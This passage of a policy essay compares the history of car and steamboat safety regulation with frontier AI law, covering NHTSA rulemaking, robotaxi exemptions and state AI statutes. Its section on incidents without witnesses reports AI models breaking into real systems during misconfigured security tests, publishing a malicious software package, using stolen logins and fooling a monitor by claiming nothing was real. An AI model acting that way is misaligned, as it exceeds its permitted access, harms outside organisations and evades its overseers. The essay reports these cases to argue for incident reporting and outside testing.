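Seat belts dominate the list, but they save only people who wear them, and fewer than 15 per cent of Americans did in 1983. The number of lives saved by vehicle technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because states made wearing belts compulsory. Legislators could have required belts in cars in 1956, but to get the full benefit they would also have needed to pass much less popular laws requiring people to wear them.

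Suppose Congress had passed the Act in 1956, with the first standards in force two years later. If that had moved progress forward by exactly ten years, cars on the road from 1960 to 1967 would have protected people as well as those of 1970 to 1977 did. Applying Kahane's savings rates for the later years to the earlier ones gives about 17,000 lives saved, or 6 per cent of the people who died in cars and light trucks in that period. The head start would have kept saving people as older cars left the roads, adding about 22,000 lives by 1977 if the savings rate is held at its 1982 level, before belt wearing became compulsory.

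The resulting total of about 40,000 is an upper estimate. It assumes that manufacturers could have produced an energy-absorbing steering column almost a decade early and that people would have worn belts as often as they did in the 1970s. Counting only the 28 per cent of savings that Simons and colleagues attribute to federal standards from 1968 to 1975 reduces the total to about 11,000. That is probably too cautious, because in 1958 manufacturers had not yet adopted much of what they were doing voluntarily by 1968.

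The case for a vehicle safety law is weaker for the 1920s and 1930s. Legislators could have required better brakes, padding and shatter-resistant glass, but they had no tested way to protect people in a serious crash, and most city victims were pedestrians. The missed opportunity was slower driving in towns. Cincinnati recorded 103 car deaths in the year it rejected engine governors that would have limited cars to 25 mph, and 201 in 1934. Nobody knows how many deaths governors would have prevented, because no large American city tried them.

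## Whether a standing safety agency kept its rules current

The 1966 Act lets a permanent expert agency, now called NHTSA, update American vehicle rules without a new statute. The agency wrote demanding rules quickly until about 1974, but rarely for decades afterwards. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars 28 years after officials first proposed a rule on them, and headlamps that Europe allowed in 2006 stayed illegal in the United States until 2022. NHTSA had the power to keep the rules current, but it often needed an order from Congress before it acted.

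### How the 1966 Act works

NHTSA issues numbered safety standards, each covering one aspect of a vehicle, such as braking or lighting. Congress required every standard to be "practicable", "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" and be "stated in objective terms". The last condition means a test should give the same result whoever carries it out. Many of the standards specify performance. The brake standard, for example, sets stopping distances.

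To change a standard, NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Anyone the rule affects can challenge it in court before it takes effect. States cannot set a different standard for the same aspect of performance, so they cannot replace an outdated federal standard with a better one.

Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA later buys and tests a sample. If a vehicle doesn't meet a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), write that Congress added the recall power "almost as an afterthought", because few crashes result from faulty equipment.

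NHTSA can also exempt a limited number of vehicles from a standard for a limited time. It can therefore loosen rules as well as tighten them, unlike the British officials who could only lower the 1896 speed limit.

### Airbags

Standard 208 required seat belts from 1967, but few people wore them. Officials began to consider "passive restraints", which protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. The two main kinds were airbags and automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v State Farm* (1983) counts about 60 official notices on the subject up to 1981. The main decisions were these:

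| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes passive restraints |
| 1970 | The department adds them to Standard 208 |
| 1972 | The department sets a deadline of August 1975, but a court rejects the test method |
| 1974 | Congress bans a rival device, the ignition interlock |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement and proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars |
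| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores it, starting with large 1982 models |
| 1981 | Under Secretary Andrew Lewis, NHTSA first delays and then cancels it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court overturns the cancellation |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule, phased in from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all new cars from the 1998 models |

In 1972 the court accepted that the department could require passive restraints, but found the crash test insufficiently objective. Its decision left in place only one option, which let manufacturers fit an interlock instead until 1975. The interlock stopped the engine from starting unless the front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. Ford had promoted this option, and Mashaw and Harfst note that it entered the proposal after Ford executives met President Richard Nixon.

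Most manufacturers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned rules requiring the interlock or warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future rules on passive restraints.

Coleman found in 1976 that passive restraints worked and were affordable, but he feared another public revolt, so he proposed a trial. Adams disagreed and dropped the trial within months of taking office. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

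NHTSA said it cancelled the rule in 1981 because it could no longer predict a large safety benefit from a rule costing about $1 billion. It had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. Lewis had reopened the question because the car industry was in serious difficulty.

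All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider an obvious alternative, which was to require airbags if manufacturers were using detachable belts to avoid the purpose of the rule. The Court also held that an agency must explain cancelling a rule as carefully as it explains a new one, and that changing circumstances do not in themselves favour deregulation.

Dole's 1984 rule still let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. She offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat belt laws by 1989. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of those laws met her conditions. In 1991, Congress made airbags themselves compulsory.

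People died because of the delay, though probably fewer than NHTSA's early forecasts implied. Kahane's estimate of the lives frontal airbags saved in 2012 is about a quarter of the 1977 estimate for passive restraints, partly because most people wore seat belts by then.

Early airbags also killed people. NHTSA's crash test required them to protect an unbelted adult dummy at 30 mph, so they inflated with great force. By 2008 they had killed almost 300 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997 so that manufacturers could fit less forceful airbags. In 2000 it adopted new tests covering children and small adults. Correcting the standard took much less time than creating it, because the deaths gave NHTSA clear evidence and manufacturers wanted the change.

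### Adaptive headlamps

An adaptive headlamp uses sensors to detect other vehicles and dims only the part of its main beam that would dazzle their drivers, so it still lights pedestrians and animals at the roadside. Europe has permitted such lamps since 2006, according to SEMA's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights* (2022).

The American lighting standard recognised a lower beam and an upper beam, and set the brightness of each at fixed points. A beam that was bright on one side and dim on the other matched neither. The standard specified results, but because it assumed a certain kind of lamp, it had much the same effect as a technology-specific rule.

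In 2013 Toyota asked NHTSA to allow adaptive headlamps, and the agency proposed a rule in 2018. In November 2021 Congress ordered it to finish the rule by late 2023 (Ratchet+Wrench, *Advanced Headlights Approved By NHTSA*, 2022). NHTSA issued the final rule in February 2022, nearly two years early. It had proposed the rule three years before Congress acted, so the order probably sped up the rule but did not start it.

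Under the new rule, manufacturers generally had to redesign or retest systems that they already sold in Europe before selling them in the United States. NHTSA had written its own track tests for glare and set stricter limits on the transition between the bright and dim parts of the beam. Several petitioners asked NHTSA to reconsider. It did not answer until 30 December 2024, when it rejected every petition in *Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment, Adaptive Driving Beam Headlamps* (2024).

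NHTSA had good reason to test for glare, since a lamp that blinds oncoming drivers can cause crashes. But by 2022 European drivers had used adaptive lamps for about sixteen years, so the agency had plenty of experience to study before it insisted on a different test.

### Standards written for human drivers

Most vehicle standards assume that a person is driving. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said that nobody writing standards in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s "had a crystal ball", according to Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The standards stopped companies from selling vehicles designed without a steering wheel and pedals, but they did not ban driverless cars. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, avoided the problem by using cars that had these controls.

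NHTSA first asked the public about these obstacles in February 2018. It completed a rule on protecting the occupants of automated vehicles in March 2022. Then, in 2026, it proposed changes for vehicles that no human can drive:

| Standard | Existing requirement | Proposed change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | A display of gear positions in the driver's view | No display needed | March 2026 |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting, wiping and washing | No such systems needed | March 2026 |
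| 110 | A tyre label on the "driver's side" | A label on the left or in another approved place | April 2026 |
| 135 | Brakes that the driver works by hand or foot | No manual brake control, but the same stopping distances | June 2026 |

The brake proposal was still pending on 30 July. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA explains that a gear display keeps drivers from choosing the wrong gear, which nobody can do in a car without manual controls. The change is simple, but it came eight years after the first request for comments.

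NHTSA still has more difficult standards to update. Its *Modernizing Safety Standards for Automated Vehicles* describes research that examines the obstacles standard by standard, and the first two volumes cover 30 standards. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects the long and complex lighting standard to take more time.

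Exemptions offer a faster route. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), another law firm's review, describes how Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. Zoox had to show that its vehicle, which has no manual controls, would be at least as safe as one that complied. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments and granted the exemption at the end of July 2026, about ten months after the application. This allowed Zoox to charge passengers for rides once it had state and local approval. General Motors had applied in 2022 to use a similar vehicle, the Cruise Origin, but gave up in 2024 without receiving a decision.

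Popa (2026) reports in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* that the exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 a year, so an exemption is enough for a trial but not for the business Amazon is planning. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told the Associated Press that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application.

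His complaint points to a larger gap, because no federal standard tests whether an automated system drives well. NHTSA's brake proposal would measure how quickly a vehicle can stop, but not whether its software brakes at the right moment. In December 2020, the agency asked for ideas on how to judge automated driving. Its 2026 plans, published by the Office of Management and Budget, include another rulemaking on the subject that would begin by seeking public comment. In June 2026, it withdrew a proposed voluntary scheme for overseeing automated vehicles. Companies had shown little interest in joining the scheme, and safety groups considered it too weak.

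NHTSA has meanwhile dealt with unsafe automated driving after it happens. A standing order requires companies to report crashes, and in May 2026 those reports led the agency to investigate the robotaxi company Avride. Most companies do not report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

### From rules to recalls

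Mashaw and Harfst argue that by the mid-1970s NHTSA had begun to rely on responding to problems after they occurred. Between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. Judges wanted evidence that a new technology worked in real traffic, but manufacturers had little reason to put it on the road until a rule required it. This was a particular problem for rules meant to force the industry to develop new technology.

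Courts treated recalls much more generously than rules. NHTSA could win a recall case by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, without proving why it failed or that anyone had been hurt. Congress strengthened the recall power in 1974 by requiring free repairs and doubling fines. White House officials demanded cost-benefit studies of new rules, but not of recalls. NHTSA recalled about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970 and more than 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

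The shift also moved influence over the agency's decisions from engineers to lawyers and cost-benefit analysts. NHTSA transferred the head of its rulemaking office, who had championed ambitious standards, to a research site in East Liberty, Ohio, and replaced him with a policy planner.

This was probably a poor exchange for safety. A 2008 study of 5,471 crashes attributed only 2.4 per cent of them to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those vehicles were worn out or badly maintained, not defective. Recalls may do more good than that figure implies, since by one statistical estimate they reduce accidents involving the recalled model by about 10 per cent. But a recall only restores a car to the safety its maker intended, whereas a new standard can make every later car safer.

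Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of NHTSA rulemaking. The agency later issued more rules, mostly because Congress ordered it to, but they usually required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting. Such rules provoke few lawsuits, but they add little safety except for buyers of the cheaper models that would have received the equipment last.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputed this account in Senate testimony in 2013. He said that NHTSA had kept issuing many rules, that recalls had not risen after the court decisions, and that the agency had won most of a wider set of cases. His own figures show that final rules fell from 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the next decade, but he did not accept that NHTSA had retreated from rulemaking.

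A count of rules also gives a corrected test procedure the same weight as an airbag requirement. NHTSA's 2004 study of its standards found that about 98 per cent of their cost for a 2001 car came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later upgrades to two of them. Mashaw and Harfst are therefore persuasive that demanding rules became rare, but less so that courts were the main reason. The industry was struggling by 1980, and President Ronald Reagan had promised it relief from regulation. Mashaw and Harfst themselves say that the Ice Age had more causes than were needed to produce it.

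### The case for slow procedure

Even a slow agency can do a lot of good, and Simons and colleagues credit the federal standards with saving more than 550,000 lives. Mashaw and Harfst doubt such totals because manufacturers had introduced all 18 of the car technologies covered by an earlier NHTSA study before a standard required them. Fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when their standards took effect.

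They also point out that most of the fall in the death rate would have happened anyway. NHTSA estimated that without the safety technologies it studied, vehicle occupant deaths per 100 million miles would have fallen from 4.61 in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25, so about 72 per cent of the improvement had other causes. But the 2002 rate would have been about 74 per cent higher without the technologies, and manufacturers would not have put some of them in every car so soon without a rule.

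Slow procedure can also protect a rule from the industry it regulates. In 1981 an administration that wanted to help carmakers tried to cancel the passive-restraint rule, and the Supreme Court later stopped it because the agency's reasons were inadequate. If NHTSA had been free to change standards without justifying the changes, airbags might have arrived sooner under Adams, but Lewis could also have abolished the requirement for good.

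Courts sometimes caught mistakes too. In 1978 a federal appeals court suspended a requirement for antilock brakes on heavy trucks, after the systems had failed on the road and in some cases made trucks more dangerous. NHTSA did not require them again until 1995, when the technology was much more reliable. The court was probably right to suspend the rule, but if NHTSA had been able to repair the standard in stages, reliable antilock brakes might have come into use before the 1990s.

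### Type approval under the UN regulations

European countries, Japan and many others use vehicle regulations agreed through the United Nations. Under this system, called type approval, a national authority tests or reviews a new model before sale, and the other participating countries accept its approval. Government delegates meet several times a year to amend the regulations. An amendment normally takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries applying that regulation object within six months.

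This makes revision routine. In 2020 the delegates adopted a regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, and cautiously limited them to 60 km/h. Two years later, when they had more confidence in the technology, they agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes.

In June 2026 the same UN forum approved a global regulation for automated driving and amended about 90 other regulations to deal with driverless vehicles, according to Covington. The United States voted in favour, but the regulation has no legal force there until NHTSA completes its own rulemaking.

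The UN system also has weaknesses. Industry experts take part in the technical groups that draft amendments, while ordinary road users rarely follow the work. Manufacturers can also choose which country's authority approves a model, so an authority that wants their business has a reason to be lenient. American procedure gives outsiders a better chance to challenge a weak rule, but useful rules take longer to adopt.

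### What made updating faster or slower

NHTSA moved fastest when removing obsolete requirements. It proposed the deletions in May 2025 and issued the 14 final rules in June 2026. It was also fairly quick to require proven technology. Its rule requiring electronic stability control on heavy vehicles took just over three years from proposal to completion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

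Rules for new technology took longer because the agency first had to invent a test. NHTSA asked in 1991 what standard electric vehicles might need, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2000. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* dates the standard to 2010, but that was the year of a major revision. Having a separate standard for each component also slowed the work on driverless cars, because NHTSA had to find and amend the same assumption about a human driver in dozens of places.

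Deadlines from Congress helped NHTSA act on both airbags and headlamps. Changes of government hindered it, with four reversals on passive restraints between 1976 and 1984. Delays can continue even after NHTSA finishes a rule. In April 2026 it postponed new seat belt warnings until September 2028, after manufacturers asked for more time. It has also moved to delay compulsory automatic emergency braking by two years, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

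An executive order of January 2025 makes it even harder to add requirements, because agencies must take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. This pushes NHTSA towards removing old rules, which helps to end the requirement for windscreen wipers on driverless cars but not to introduce a test of how well those cars drive.

Officials and legislators have suggested two ways to speed up NHTSA's work. The agency's chief counsel said in 2026 that it might revive negotiated rulemaking, in which companies and other interested groups help draft a rule (Mobility Engineering, *WCX*, 2026). This could reduce lawsuits, but it would give the industry more influence over the text. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would require NHTSA to review its standards every four years and decide exemption requests within one year. The review would only identify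 possible reforms, so NHTSA would still have to take each one through the ordinary procedure.

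## How far cars and frontier AI are comparable

Early car regulation shows how rules for an unfamiliar machine can go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how long governments should wait before regulating frontier AI. AI changes faster than cars did, its failures are harder to see and measure, and some experts fear a failure that nobody could correct afterwards. These differences favor early rules that produce information over fixed technical limits.

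### What an analogy can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is software, that private firms lead its development and that it has far more uses than a bomb. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable.

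Hatz is right about concepts but gives historical warnings too much credit. A past failure is a warning only if its cause is present again. The 1865 Act failed because Parliament applied narrow limits to a broad class of machines, and an AI law could do the same even if AI models have little in common with cars. The claim that early rules made a country lose its industry depends much more on how similar cars and AI are, because it rests on how firms learn and where they can move.

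The analogy people choose also influences the laws they choose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and power, argues that people who compare AI to social media favour content moderation and data protection rules, while those who see it as a general-purpose technology favour rules based on tiers of risk. It calls the result an "incoherent patchwork". Comparing one feature at a time avoids some of this problem, since cars may match AI well on one point and badly on another.

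| Feature | Early motor vehicles | Frontier AI | Effect on the case for early rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow until the 1880s, then fast | New models within weeks | Weaker for fixed numbers, but waiting is also less useful |
| Visibility of harm | Witnesses on the spot | Sometimes only a developer's records | Stronger for reporting duties |
| Reversibility | Society could learn from deaths and change the law | Possibly no second attempt | Stronger, if the rule reduces the danger |
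| Number of makers | Hundreds | A few at the frontier | Stronger, with more risk of industry influence |
| Relocation | Factories could move, roads could not | Firms can train and test models elsewhere | Weaker for one country acting alone |
| Breadth of use | Mainly transport | Most work done on a computer | Weaker for a single code |
| Measuring danger | Weight easy, speed hard at first | Tests miss serious behaviour | Weaker for numerical limits, stronger for outside testing |

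### Speed of change

Early cars improved quickly. Speeds in French races more than doubled in five years, while the British speed limit stayed the same for seven.

AI developers work to a shorter timetable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reported in November that Google was still speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon was only a small improvement, so frequent releases are weak evidence of rapid progress, and measures of ability are better. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and none in the fourth.

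Fixed numbers can therefore go out of date within a few years. Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of training a model at SB 1047's compute threshold would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million, so it would soon have stopped covering models of that size. By contrast, the 1865 Act was about thirty years old when the first imported petrol cars reached British roads.

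Rapid change is a weaker argument for waiting to regulate AI than it was for cars. In 1907 Lord Allendale could reasonably hope that the car would soon settle into a lasting form. There is no similar prospect yet for AI, so the evidence a government gathers while it waits also goes out of date.

### Incidents without witnesses

People could see when a horse bolted, and the constable at Paddock Wood caught Walter Arnold because Arnold drove a Benz past the constable's cottage window. An AI failure, by contrast, may leave no sign that anyone outside the developer can recognise.

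In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

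In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered in August. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

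Other organisations reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed a breakout from an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

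Under the 1861 Act, local inhabitants could complain about an engine because they had seen or heard it. Someone harmed by an AI intrusion might not know that a model was responsible, and a regulator might depend on the developer to find out. This is a strong reason to require records and incident reports early, but it does not show that such intrusions are common. The models ran without the security safeguards that released versions have, and Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer, thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

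### Makers, relocation and breadth of use

Britain gained 334 car makers between 1895 and 1904. By contrast, Lindsey cites a 2023 article that attributes the vast majority of AI model development to five private firms. A regulator can watch five firms closely, which makes early rules cheaper to enforce.

But a small group of large firms can also shape the rules. Lindsey's example is the US Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The biggest meatpackers opposed federal inspection until public trust in their products collapsed, then supported it on condition that taxpayers paid for it. The Act's compliance costs were harder for smaller competitors to bear.

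A regulator also cannot assume that only the largest developers matter. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used an estimated 3 per cent of SB 1047's computation threshold, but on one benchmark it outscored frontier models from a few months earlier.

Relocation is a bigger problem for AI law than it was for early car law. A firm could build cars abroad, but anyone who drove one in Britain had to obey British rules. Those rules did most of their damage by making cars hard to test. An AI developer facing similar rules can move its testing and training to another country. Critics of SB 1047 predicted that developers would do this, but the veto left the prediction untested.

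Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips somewhat like uranium, because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium, and once a developer releases a model's files, others can copy them. A country acting alone can therefore regulate the sale and use of AI more reliably than its development.

AI has many uses, which weakens the case for a single early code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A law that treated all AI alike would repeat the mistake of 1865 on a larger scale. A rule about one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, could be much narrower.

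### Measuring danger

AI regulators have no measure of danger comparable to those available for early road vehicles. Victorian officials had no good way to measure an engine's speed, but they could weigh it, and by the 1920s statisticians could calculate road deaths per mile.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulation it later built of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. That improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. One type of automated monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

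Car regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had to write that software, but an AI model may react to signs of a test without anyone intending it to.

Developers' own risk assessments are not a reliable substitute. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development. It judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model had problems with its sample size and questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that technical progress has outpaced many frameworks for evaluating AI.

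A numerical limit on danger is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. But poor measurement is also a reason to require outside testing soon, because nobody will develop better tests without access to the models and a duty to do so.

### The irreversibility argument

Each car crash killed a few people, and as deaths accumulated, researchers and legislators could learn from thousands of reports. Congress was late, but it could still act. After a catastrophic AI failure, such as losing control of systems that keep improving themselves, there might be no chance to try again.

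The argument rests on an asymmetry between two mistakes. A government that regulates too strictly can repeal the rule and recover much of the lost ground, as Britain did after 1896. A government that regulates too weakly before an irreversible disaster cannot. A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a rule, *r* the share of that probability the rule removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if:

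*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If *p* is 1 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, the rule is worth having if it costs less than a thousandth of the loss. A loss on the scale of civilisation would then justify a very expensive rule.

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. She also reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, say some safety advocates have given up on a policy solution, and call this premature. Christiano's warning is an expert judgement, and there are no statistics like those on road deaths to check it against.

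Nuclear history offers another argument for starting early. According to Hatz, Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project and concluded that secrecy would not give a leading AI developer much of a head start. A developer that left safety work until just before it built a powerful system would have little time to do it, because rivals would be close behind.

The main objection, from Lindsey, is that lawmakers who lack evidence about a danger tend to make arbitrary rules, such as the speed limits of 1865. In the inequality, an arbitrary rule has an *r* close to zero, so even the prospect of an enormous loss cannot justify it. A rule can also increase risk. Hatz cites a model of technology races in which investment in safety does this by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. Strict rules can cause irreversible harm too, such as deaths from a disease that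 a delayed medicine would have cured.

Steamboats provide a good example of an arbitrary remedy. After a high-pressure boiler exploded in New York harbour in 1824, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed an inquiry into outlawing such boilers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that low-pressure boilers, which a ban would have left in use, had caused more injuries in the early years.

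Lawmakers can still act without guessing at a remedy. They can require developers to test models, keep records, report incidents and let outsiders check the results. These duties do not depend on knowing how a catastrophe would happen, and they make later rules less arbitrary. Some of the harm is also no longer speculative. The Anthropic incidents were small failures that developers could learn from, because the models did not hide their actions or pursue goals beyond their tasks, and the company has since added tests for the behaviour. The incidents give some hope that warnings would come before a disaster, but also show that a developer can overlook a warning for months.

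Information alone would not stop a catastrophe that was already close. Officials would need the power to halt training or release, and they would have to use it on poor evidence. The irreversibility argument is strong enough to justify preparing such a power, but it would be useful only if officials could recognise the danger in time.

### The rules people forget

The flag rule is famous because it is absurd. Early rules on lamps, horns, brakes, number plates and driving licences rarely appear in arguments about AI, although Britain still has all of them in some form.

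This selection bias can even favour rules that probably never existed, such as Pennsylvania's supposed dismantling bill, because people don't invent stories about sensible brake regulations.

A rule's survival does not prove that it works, since the 4 mph limit for the heaviest engines lasted until 1930. But the more useful rules that lasted addressed dangers that later vehicles shared, such as darkness, weak brakes and untraceable drivers, and were easy to obey. Several named a component, so a technology-specific rule can last if later machines still need that component. The rules that became outdated prescribed a crew and a speed suited to one kind of machine.

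Supporters of regulation also select their cases. They remember disasters that followed weak laws, but when a technology stayed fairly safe without special rules, there is no comparable event to remember. Hatz reports similar worries about nuclear history, where scholars have a single case, a possibly biased record and no way to observe what would have happened under a different policy.

### American steamboats, 1838 to 1871

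Lindsey's main contrast to the flag rule is the first steamboat safety law, which was too weak. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed the law that July. District judges appointed inspectors to certify that boilers were safe, but the Act set no standard of safety. Boat owners paid the inspectors a fee for each visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

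Congress tried again in 1852, thirty-three days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay*. It required inspectors to license pilots and engineers and to test boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Enforcement remained uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress strengthened central control of the inspectors and let them limit passenger numbers. Lindsey concludes that AI needs detailed rules, a central expert regulator and controls on use as well as design.

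The statistics support the case for competent inspection, but the evidence comes mainly from the 1852 Act, because the figures stop too early to test the 1871 Act. Langlois and colleagues estimated boiler explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. After the 1852 Act, the explosion rate fell sharply, and in 1853 it was 77 per cent below the predicted rate. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 42 per cent, because boats were already becoming safer and would probably have continued to do so without the Act.

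Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation. In the 1830s the government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. The suggestion is plausible, but the statistical model did not test it.

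Other figures show an improvement after 1852. Mashaw (2008) cites an official report that deaths on the western rivers fell from 1,571 in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after. The earlier total came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving that total to adjust for the difference still leaves a fall of about 60 per cent, while traffic was growing.

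The inspectors also avoided some faults of technology-specific rules. When they approved a safety device, they said boat owners could use any alternative that worked as well. The Treasury had less success when it introduced one patented device, the Evans safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the guard as a failure.

The 1838 Act provided for inspectors but had no agreed test, which the 1852 Act added. AI regulation today is closer to 1838 in this respect, because a government can appoint inspectors but nobody yet has a test for dangerous AI behaviour as clear as the pressure test for a boiler.

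Steamboats are weaker evidence about timing because Congress was regulating a mature machine with a long record of deaths, much as it did with cars in 1966. By the late 1830s, the western steamboat engine had reached the form it would keep, and boilers had been exploding for more than twenty years.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about scope applies most strongly to AI, because it concerns how statutes work. A legislature that defines AI broadly should impose only duties that would still make sense for a system nobody has imagined. The need for easy revision applies almost as strongly, since AI can make a number written into a statute obsolete much faster than cars did.

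The American delay in regulating car safety is moderately relevant to frontier AI. It shows that governments can wait too long after a remedy exists, but few remedies for AI risk are as well tested as seat belts were by the early 1960s. AI developers can already keep records and report incidents, so the case against delay is strongest for requiring them to do so.

The lesson for industry is weaker. Britain's experience is a reason to be careful about restricting training and testing, but it is a poor guide to the cost of reporting requirements. The estimated delay of two to five years also cannot be applied to AI, where a few firms dominate and products cross borders immediately.

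The history of early car regulation gives almost no guidance on whether to act before a possible catastrophe, because car accidents never threatened a society's ability to respond to them. Supporters and opponents of early action have to argue this question mainly from evidence about AI.

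## What the record implies for frontier AI law

The frontier AI laws now in force or about to take effect could become outdated much as the motor laws did. Three American states have written the same compute threshold into statute, and none lets an official change it. The motor record favours laws that let officials raise or lower thresholds, make reporting duties permanent, and set expiry dates only for the most specific technical rules. It gives little support for a single expiry date for a whole law.

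### How current laws handle change

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York adopted the final version of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as using the same template. Each covers developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

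The main duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

| Law | Threshold | Who may change it | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
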